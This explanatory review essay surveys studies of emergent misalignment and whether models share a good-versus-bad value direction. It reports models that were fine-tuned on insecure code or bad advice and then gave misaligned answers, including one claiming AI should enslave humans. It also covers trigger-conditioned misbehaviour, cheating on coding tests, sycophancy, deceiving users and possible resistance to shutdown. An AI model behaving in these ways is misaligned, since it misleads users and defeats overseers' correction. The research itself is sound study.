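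Refusal looks most like a later step that uses the model's recognition of harm, with some separate inputs for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Post-training seems to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, much as it strengthened the influence of valence on OLMo's choices between zones. This is a form of reuse, but post-training may be reusing a representation of harm rather than a general good-versus-bad direction.

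Gilg and colleagues' evil persona reversed the preference vector's scores for harmful and benign replies, so it could be used to test whether harm and dislike share a representation. If the persona also reversed the harmfulness direction's scores, they probably do. If the direction still marked the requests as harmful, Gemma would be representing harm separately from its current persona's preferences.

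## Why training on one bad behaviour can produce others

Mushtaq and colleagues found that training a model to stop refusing one kind of request can weaken its refusals in related areas. In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spreads much further, to questions unrelated to the training. If a model's preferences share a good-versus-bad direction, changing how the model responds to one bad thing could change how it responds to many others. That would explain the spread, but other mechanisms could too.

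### The insecure-code experiment

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

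The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Usually, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the bad behaviour must fall outside the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't show emergent misalignment just by giving more of it.

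The training data need not be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

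Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment when a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it can't pass on a writer's whole manner as example answers can. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. However, wrong answers were already bad before training, unlike the emoji in the maze.

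### Why a shared direction would predict the spread

Suppose a model tends to produce whatever it represents as good. Training could get it to write insecure code by raising the value of insecure code alone, much as DPO raised single words along the value axis, and nothing else would need to change. Training could also weaken or reverse the link between value and choice, so that the model starts to produce things it represents as bad. That would affect everything the direction covers, including cruelty, fraud and perhaps false statements. So a shared direction predicts emergent misalignment only if training changes this link or moves many bad things along the direction together.

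Simple arithmetic suggests why training might do this. Each example pushes the model towards its own answer. A push towards leaving out a password check does little for an example about file permissions, but a push towards "bad" helps a little with both. Suppose that each of the 6,000 examples pushes with a strength of 1 in a direction unrelated to the others, and with a strength of only 0.1 towards "bad". Then:

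- the unrelated pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √6,000 ≈ 77;
- the pushes towards "bad" add up to 6,000 × 0.1 = 600.

The controls fit this account. When a user wants insecure code for a class, providing it isn't bad, so pushing the model towards "bad" would not make that answer more likely. The mathematics results also fit if false answers lie near the bad end of the same direction, as the Valence-Assent Axis would suggest.

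But a direction for "insecure code" would also help with every example, without making the model worse in general. Soligo et al. (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, and found that the general one fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation. That explains why training would favour the general solution, but that solution could be a character who behaves badly rather than a scale of good and bad.

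### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues favour the idea of a character. They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using pretraining text. It produced about 2.1 million features, and the researchers narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 questions, and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
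2. They took 1,000 features with large rises and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and confirmed that subtracting these features reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The most powerful feature activates on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Its activation had risen in every misaligned model they examined, so it might serve as a warning sign during fine-tuning. References to a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned models.

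Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, along with the character's other behaviours. This is a form of reuse, because the later training draws on a character already formed in pretraining.

The other nine features fit the idea of a single good-versus-bad direction less well. Several represent sarcasm or satire, one represents understatement and another scathing reviews. They are more similar to one another than random features are, but they have different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while adding a satire feature made it less accurate. If one direction represented everything bad, adding it should have increased both illegal recommendations and factual errors.

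OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, makes simple valence an even less likely explanation. It looked at the features that weakened most during training on bad advice. Restoring the one that weakened most, which is most active at the start of the Assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Strengthening another feature, which responds to grief and deep remorse in sad news, also reduced misalignment. Sad news is unpleasant, so if the model's behaviour depended on a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, strengthening this feature should have increased misalignment. A direction for moral goodness could still fit these results, since remorse is a decent response to harm.

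Quite different faults also appear to share a feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model trained on inaccurate health information and another that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They estimated how much each feature contributed to each behaviour, and the same feature ranked highest for both. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

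The feature promotes words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil", which suggests negative valence. But it also promotes "EVERYTHING" and "embrace", and it responds most strongly to heated political writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the feature "provocative", and the two faults may share extremity rather than badness.

### Why removing a direction can make a model better or worse

Two ablation studies seem to contradict each other. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026) mapped directions for personality traits, including two that separate socially good behaviour from bad, which they call the "Evil" vector and the Semantic Valence Vector. Ablating these directions raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them cut it to less than 3%. Drake and Eberstadt found that ablation had the opposite effect in a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating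 the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%.

It seems odd that removing "Evil" should make a model more evil. However, ablation sets the projection to zero whichever end of the direction the model was on, so its effect depends on where the model started. Suppose that positive projections are good, that an ordinary model averages +5, and that harmful training lowers this to +2. Then:

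- ablation moves the model from +2 to 0, which is worse;
- doubling the projection moves it from +2 to +4, which is better.

A model at −2 would respond in the opposite way to both. The vector's name doesn't matter here, because reversing a vector's sign doesn't change the effect of ablating it or of multiplying the existing projection. If "amplifying" means this kind of multiplication, Aneja and colleagues' results fit models that harmful training has moved towards the bad end but not past zero.

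Aneja and colleagues' term "guardrails" suggests another explanation. The model may use the direction to distinguish good conduct from bad, and may no longer avoid bad conduct without it. Measuring the misaligned models' average projection onto the direction would help decide between these explanations.

Drake and Eberstadt used a different kind of direction, the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which uses a similar method, warns that such a direction may partly encode content or style. Ablating the direction should reduce misalignment if the bad answers depend on a large projection towards the misaligned end.

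Aneja and colleagues provide the better evidence for a shared direction, because they took their vectors from a model before the harmful training. Those vectors still controlled misalignment afterwards, and the overall arrangement of personality traits had hardly changed. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's preference vector stopped predicting what the model liked. Harmful training may change how a model represents its own preferences while leaving its representation of good and bad people intact.

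### Common and domain-specific parts

If every kind of harmful training used the same direction, a direction extracted from a model trained on one dataset should also control misalignment in models trained on another. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B and used it to suppress misalignment in versions trained on different data. However, Drake and Eberstadt found that ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not remove misalignment from the 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical advice. The models differ in size, and insecure code and medical advice are very different kinds of data, so both results could be right.

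Drake and Eberstadt whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, before measuring how much the directions overlap. Whitening can greatly change the measured overlap. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. If x has a standard deviation of 10 and y has a standard deviation of 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

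After whitening, the directions from insecure code and medical advice had a cosine of 0.27. The other five pairs, each of which included risky financial advice or extreme sports, had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 before whitening to 0.04 after it. For comparison, directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. All the pairs overlap more than the control with no connection to misalignment, but most of each direction is specific to its training data.

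The same mixture appears inside a single model. Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding nine very small trainable components, called adapters, to Qwen2.5-14B. Six contributed to misalignment in general, while two contributed only within the subject of the training data. Wang and colleagues' attempt to repair a model misaligned by training on insecure code also suggests that there is a general part and a part specific to the training data. A little over a hundred examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

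*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* looks for shared structure in models' weights instead of their activations. Different kinds of harmful training changed the weights in similar directions. Models made by averaging the weights of two misaligned models in various proportions were still misaligned.

The similarity between the weight changes is good evidence that they have a common part, provided that harmless training in the same format produces less similarity. The averaged models are weaker evidence. If one model misbehaves because of a change along (1, 0) and another because of a change along (0, 1), their average has half of each change, which may be enough to cause misbehaviour even though the two changes have nothing in common.

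Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether their direction is just a sentiment direction. They took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 3.55% of the time, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.38% for a sentiment direction of the same size. The effect is small, but it suggests that whatever causes misalignment differs from a general contrast between positive and negative text.

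### When training takes the shortcut

Whether training uses an existing direction may depend on how much it can change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer parameters than updating all of a model's weights, because it adds only the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in which this addition can change the layer's output. At rank 1, the addition can move the output only along a single line, whatever the input.

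Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model became somewhat better at writing insecure code. When training could change all the weights, about 0.3% of answers were misaligned. They think a low-rank update lacks the capacity to learn insecure code separately, so it strengthens a misaligned character the model already has. They did not find this pattern in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, so it may not be general.

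Freedom alone doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, however. When Drake and Eberstadt changed all the weights, the results depended on the training data:

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The extreme sports answers were the most openly harmful, but training on them did not have the largest effect. This suggests that training does not simply push the model towards "bad" in proportion to how openly harmful the answers are. Each figure averages only two training runs, one of the base model and one of the instruction-tuned model, so the exact order may not replicate.

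An intervention during training gives another reason to doubt that training simply pushes the model along the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from that direction while it learned bad medical advice. When they removed the steering after training, about 50% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 24% after ordinary training. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. Training apparently compensated for the steering by making a larger change toward misalignment, which suggests that the misalignment direction, or something close to it, helps the model learn the task.

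### Other explanations

Training on one bad behaviour may produce others without a general good-versus-bad direction, if strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. Suppose the directions for "insecure code" and "harmful advice" have a cosine of 0.3. Moving an activation 10 units along one then moves it 3 units along the other, even if the model has no overall scale of good and bad. Drake and Eberstadt note that Minegishi and colleagues found that how close features are predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

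If this account is right, misbehaviour should be strongest in areas close to the training data. Wang and colleagues found some signs of this. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. A general direction could also produce such differences if each kind of training added its own specific effects.

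*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes safety training, returning the model towards its earlier state. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far each trained model had moved back towards the base model. Models trained on secure and insecure code moved back by similar amounts, but only those trained on insecure code with LoRA moved towards the misalignment direction. Erosion therefore occurs but does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues' results for models without safety training are also evidence against this explanation.

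Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked four models to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating every question ten times per character. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o answered either 0 or 5 in 73% of cases, compared with 19% before this training and 48% after training on secure code.

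The answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente's measure of how reliably a character repeats its answer fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of this loss isn't specific to harmful data. The models did not do detectably worse on a general knowledge test, which makes an overall loss of ability unlikely.

Inside Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente measured how many dimensions distinguish 1,000 characters. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, the effective number of dimensions is:

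(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variance give 4. The number was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, especially in the last layers. But it could fall without the model losing any distinctions. If one of the four variances grew from 1 to 9 and the others stayed at 1, the number would drop to 144/84 ≈ 1.7. This would happen if a good-versus-bad dimension came to dominate, which might also make characters' moral answers more extreme. One way to test this would be to compare the main direction of variation among characters with a valence direction, before and after training.

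A forum post on persona corruption and role miscasting in emergent misalignment distinguishes two further possibilities. Training could make every character the model plays behave worse, or it could make a bad character appear in more situations. A general shift in value would fit the first more naturally, and Wang and colleagues' account fits the second.

Some of the misalignment may not come from bad content. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after models were trained on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on harmless scatological ones. These rates are similar to some reported for training on insecure code. The models may treat odd tastes as a sign of bad character, but unfamiliar training data could also disturb their behaviour in ways that have little to do with good and bad.

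*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly found that small changes in the data could greatly alter the results. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. This casts some doubt on quick recovery, such as Wang and colleagues observed, as evidence about the underlying representation.

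### Training on good behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads because it shares a direction with other bad behaviour, good behaviour should also spread when a model is trained on it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations to test them in 12 domains, from law to engineering. A typical conversation puts the model under pressure, for example from a user who wants definite claims that the evidence doesn't support.

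These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was standard data. A baseline model received only standard data, with the same amount of computation. The model trained on beneficial behaviour scored better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

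A version trained on beneficial behaviour only in health conversations is a better test of whether such behaviour spreads to other areas. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On questions from Betley and colleagues' study, its score rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance.

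The gains seem to have come from the reward for good behaviour rather than from the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved on seven.

Training on beneficial behaviour may also limit later damage. When Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model trained this way and trained it on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. But the other model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so the protection could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on beneficial behaviour.

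These results show that good behaviour can spread between domains, but they don't show what changed in the model's activations. The model may have moved towards "good" on a general scale or become a more conscientious character. It may also have learned habits that are useful in many domains, such as checking evidence and admitting uncertainty. For example, a model rewarded for being honest about a missing study in a health conversation could apply the same habit when reporting a failed program.

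Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. A single component explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. The scores share some common factor, but a model that behaves well on one evaluation is only slightly more likely to behave well on another.

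## What a shared direction would mean for the robustness of values

Rewarding a model for good behaviour in health conversations improved its behaviour in other areas, and training models on insecure code made them behave worse in other areas. If a shared good-versus-bad direction helps cause both effects, it would affect how easily developers can give a model good values and how easily later training can undo them.

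### Good news or bad news?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the hopeful argument in February 2025, soon after the insecure-code result appeared. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him calling the result possibly "the best AI news of 2025 so far". He thought it suggested that all good things were "successfully getting tangled up with each other as a central preference vector", including skills such as writing secure code. In his account, the model has a "central good-evil discriminator", and training on insecure code retrains it to be evil.

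He said that if the parts inside an AI were loosely tied together with string, pushing on one would hardly move the others. If its alignment were a solid blob, developers could move the parts they can't see by pushing on the behaviour they can see. Training on cases that people can check could then improve the model's behaviour in cases they can't.

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to separate its preferences from its knowledge and skills. He thought the tangle between them would therefore only give people longer to use AI safely on problems such as biotechnology. He also saw a risk that if developers trained an AI not to improve itself and other pressures eventually overcame that training, the AI might turn bad in general, "like a rebellious teenager".

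Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the same result as bad news. He already expected good behaviour to generalise, since developers had found it fairly easy to make models helpful and harmless. He was surprised that training on insecure code had generalised in a counterintuitive and harmful way. He suspected that pretraining determines more of a model's final values than he had thought, which would make mistakes harder to fix. The pseudonymous commentator Janus raised another concern, that developers may be unable to change one trait, even one that seems unrelated to values, without changing the model's whole alignment.

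### How far one change spreads

A simple linear model makes both the hope and the worry precise. Represent each behaviour as a vector x of length 1, and suppose that the model's utility for a behaviour is w · x, where w is a list of weights. The most efficient way to raise the utility of behaviour i is to move w in the direction of xᵢ. If training adds ηxᵢ to w, where η is the size of the step, then:

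- the utility of behaviour i rises by η(xᵢ · xᵢ) = η;
- the utility of any other behaviour j changes by η(xᵢ · xⱼ).

The spillover, as a fraction of the trained effect, is therefore the cosine between the two vectors. Suppose telling the truth has a loading of 0.8 on a shared good-versus-bad direction, meaning its vector extends 0.8 along that direction, and being kind has a loading of 0.5. If the vectors are otherwise perpendicular, the spillover is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. Training that raises the utility of telling the truth by 10 units also raises the utility of kindness by 4. Cruelty, with a loading of −0.5, has a spillover of −40%, so its utility falls by 4.

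In this model, a shared direction spreads the effects of bad training as much as those of good training. For example, training that lowers the utility of telling the truth by 10 units also makes kindness 4 units less attractive and cruelty 4 units more attractive.

The model also gives a partial answer to Janus. The honesty vector has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to the shared direction. Changing w only along that component would affect honesty and nothing else, but the step would have to be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as large as a step along the whole honesty vector to have the same effect on honesty. Sharing therefore makes a narrow change less efficient but still possible, which fits Soligo et al.'s finding that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind. Developers could use a narrow change to correct one trait without affecting the rest, as Mushtaq and colleagues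 partly managed with refusals, but someone could also use one to make a model dishonest while leaving its other good traits intact.

Real training can also change the vectors, and the amount of spillover can depend on context. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and those models misbehaved on other questions only when the trigger appeared. Zershaaneh Qureshi, in an account of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-wrote the study, uses the term "conditional misalignment" for cases where a model passes standard safety tests but misbehaves in contexts the testers didn't think to try. A shared direction wouldn't protect against this, because training could change how the model uses the direction in only one context.

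### Does the direction point towards goodness?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the book's companion site, treats emergent misalignment as a minor piece of good news but doubts that the "goodness" direction represents actual goodness. Many things correlate with goodness but differ from it in important ways. The direction might, for instance, put too much weight on social consensus and too little on uncomfortable truths. The page cites Llama 2's refusal to explain how to gut a fish, on the grounds that this was not an ethical activity.

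Small differences between how a model scores options and how good they really are can matter more when the model has more options. Suppose a model scores each option as 0.8 times its real goodness plus 0.6 times how much people would approve of it. An option with a goodness of 2 and an approval of 0 scores 1.6. A harmful but very popular option, with a goodness of −1 and an approval of 5, scores 2.2, so the model prefers it. An assistant choosing between a few ordinary replies may never encounter an option like the second one, but a superintelligence searching through millions of plans probably would.

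Some models mix moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of 68 sentences that described good or bad acts and contained varying numbers of errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 for grammar to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

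Qwen's ratings of economic value showed a similar effect. When a sentence described an act and mentioned an unrelated object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, the ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with how moral the act was and no more than 0.30 with the object's actual price. Cho and colleagues then tried to remove the moral information. Ordinary ablation, which subtracts the activations' projection onto a moral direction, had given unreliable results, so they subtracted twice the projection, which reverses it. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so moral information had apparently been interfering with the ratings.

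These kinds of value also overlapped in the activations of base models, so post-training isn't needed to produce the overlap. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the many uses of the word "good", and suggest that it could help explain emergent misalignment. But in the models' behaviour, moral content changed ratings of grammar and price, while grammar and price hardly changed moral ratings. A single shared scale doesn't easily explain this asymmetry, because spillover in the linear model is the same in both directions. However, the moral differences in the sentences may have been much larger than the grammatical ones. The large closed models also rated morality and grammar separately, so the confusion isn't inevitable.

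More capable models might also have a more accurate concept of goodness. In a 2026 forum debate, *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models learned a "natural abstraction" of goodness, meaning a concept that very different minds would tend to form because it fits how things really are. If he is right, the direction in such models could be more than a rough correlate of human approval.

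His opponent replies that neither people nor models have found such a concept, and that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt. Davidad says he regained confidence in the idea over the past year by talking to language models about it. This is weak evidence, because models adapt to the person they are talking to. The forum post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues more cautiously that if an AI's values do pass through a narrow bottleneck, its alignment might generalise, but not necessarily to values compatible with human ones.

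### Having a concept and acting on it

*If Anyone Builds It* also objects that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. ChatGPT, for example, has encouraged psychotic people's delusions even though it will say that nobody should. Models can switch between characters, so their behavior depends on whatever selects the character, and that may have little to do with the concept of goodness.

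Earlier results support the distinction. Base OLMo already had nearly the same valence direction as the finished model, but steering along it barely affected the base model's choices. In Gemma, a prompt alone made the preference vector score cruel replies above kind ones. Even davidad accepts that current models often deceive their users and don't robustly act on the goodness he thinks they have grasped.

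The book's main argument compares training an AI to natural selection, which favoured creatures that spread their genes but produced humans who care about other things. In a December 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied that those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive. A pretrained model does have human concepts of good and bad, so training could make them into motives. This shows only that a concept of goodness could drive an AI, and Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motives.

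Carlsmith also replies that an AI's values needn't be perfect. The objection about correlates of goodness concerns an AI with unlimited power that pursues its direction as far as possible. He notes that giving a human that position would be dangerous too. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely and accept correction and shutdown, a property called corrigibility. Such an AI could still refuse to take part in something abhorrent, as long as it didn't resist being retrained.

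According to a well-known argument, small errors in an AI's values become disastrous under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith knows of no comparable argument that small errors would make an AI incorrigible. An AI with odd motives will behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations, but this causes a catastrophe only if it happens in the situations that matter and gives the AI dangerous power. He accepts that an AI pursuing long-term goals could have reasons to resist shutdown, and that developers must overcome this problem.

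If he is right, the effect of a shared direction on corrigibility depends on where corrigibility lies on it. Making a model "better" in general may not make it easier to correct, because an AI convinced of its own goodness could see shutdown as a harm to prevent. In that case, accepting correction would have a negative loading in the linear model, and training on other virtues would weaken it. Jagadeesh and colleagues included openness to correction among the traits they rewarded, so their results don't show whether it would have improved if they had rewarded only the others.

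### What a single score leaves out

A general direction could accurately represent what is good and still give no guidance when two good things conflict. Suppose a model scores a reply as αh + βk, where h measures its honesty, k measures its kindness, and the weights α and β add up to 1. In most training examples, the better reply is both honest and kind (h = 1, k = 1), and the worse one is neither (h = −1, k = −1). The gap between their scores is 2α + 2β = 2 for any choice of weights, so these examples don't determine how much weight the model gives to honesty relative to kindness.

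Suppose the model must choose between a hurtful truth (h = 1, k = −1) and a comforting lie (h = −1, k = 1). The truth's score minus the lie's is 2(α − β). With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the truth scores 0.8 higher, and with the weights swapped, the lie scores 0.8 higher. Two models could therefore agree on every training example and make opposite choices here. More easy examples wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the weights.

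The total score also hides the conflict between honesty and kindness. If the weights are equal, a hurtful truth scores 0, and so does a bland remark that is neutral on both. To tell them apart, the model needs at least one more direction, such as one for honesty minus kindness. A single direction could still represent the final evaluation, but something earlier in the model would have to set the weights. The right weights may differ between a patient asking about a test result and a friend asking about a haircut.

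### Training one value and measuring others

A model can become kinder while becoming less honest. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the replies in real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the new versions with supervised fine-tuning. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, this training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

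Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations did not have this effect. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so fine-tuning in general isn't the cause. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

If warmth and accuracy were both good and otherwise unrelated, training for one should have slightly improved the other. With the loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 used earlier, a negative spillover would require the parts of the two vectors outside the shared direction to have a cosine below about −0.77. A simpler explanation is that a warm style has little to do with the model's representation of goodness. Ibrahim and colleagues expected the result because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others,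 and models learn from their writing. In either case, human text already combines warmth with error, and a general good-versus-bad direction did not prevent training from reproducing that combination.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested a wider range of values. For each of 15 values, they selected pairs from public preference data in which only one answer expressed the value. They labelled that answer as preferred, even when the original label was the opposite, and trained eight models on the pairs with DPO. Some of the spillover was between closely related values. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity also expressed innovation.

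Effects on safety partly followed the good-versus-bad pattern. When given 500 harmful instructions, models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often, while models trained for violence or deception refused less often. But training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did. Creativity isn't usually considered bad, so its effect must come from something else, perhaps a greater willingness to comply with any request.

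All 15 values, including violence and deception, also made the models use more empathetic language and validate the user more. With a shared good-versus-bad direction, violence should have made the models less empathetic. The common cause may be a chatty style found in all of the preference data.

These side effects come from prompting as well as training. Arora and colleagues measured them with a prompt that also told each model to express its target value, and in chat models most of the effect came from the prompt. In Mistral's chat model, the target value appeared in 2.8% of replies with neither training nor the prompt, 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone, and 48.8% with both. The results may therefore reflect how a model behaves when told to be creative more than where it stores a learned preference for creativity.

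### Separate directions for separate values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), are close together, and conflicting values are on opposite sides. If models represent values this way, they have some information about conflicts between values that a single score leaves out.

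*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that, among ten of these values, related ones had similar directions, but so did some opposing ones, such as security and self-direction. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) found a better match with the circle for 20 values. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between directions had a rank correlation of up to 0.51 with the theory's predictions.

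The second study, however, subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one before comparing them, which can turn similar directions into opposite ones. Suppose the vector for security is 0.8 along a shared direction and 0.6 along a second, perpendicular one, and the vector for self-direction is 0.8 and −0.6 along the same two. Their cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so they are somewhat similar. Subtracting their average removes the shared part and leaves 0.6 and −0.6, which have a cosine of −1. A general direction can therefore exist alongside a structured set of separate values, and whether the conflict between two values is visible depends on the subtraction. The shared part may not represent goodness, though. Abootorabi and colleagues contrasted answers expressing a value with neutral ones, so it could reflect only that an answer expresses some value.

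They also steered the model towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. Compatible values rose and opposing ones fell, but only after they subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average change in each value. If steering towards benevolence raised universalism by 12 points and power by 8, when the average rise was 10, power would count as falling by 2. The measure therefore can't show whether promoting one value weakens its opposite or strengthens it less than average.

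Abootorabi and colleagues also found a weaker match with the theory in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where the highest correlation was 0.33. Directions optimised to produce the desired answers, including some trained with a loss like DPO's, changed the target value about as well as the other directions but showed no significant match with the circle. They also had less predictable effects on related values. Although DPO changes a model's weights rather than adding one vector, these results are some reason to doubt that training on one value will automatically preserve its relationships with others.

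It may be possible to change a single trade-off directly. *Geometry of Values* trained small Llama models to favour one value over another, using 12,000 dilemmas in which honesty, justice and autonomy conflict in pairs. It took the resulting change in the models' weights, called a task vector, and removed the part that lay along the change produced by general instruction-following training. The remainder still carried the value preference and can be used to produce a model with the opposite preference. This separates a preference between two good things from instruction-following. Checking whether the reversed model still judges ordinary kindness and cruelty as before would help show whether the preference is also separate from a general sense of good and bad.

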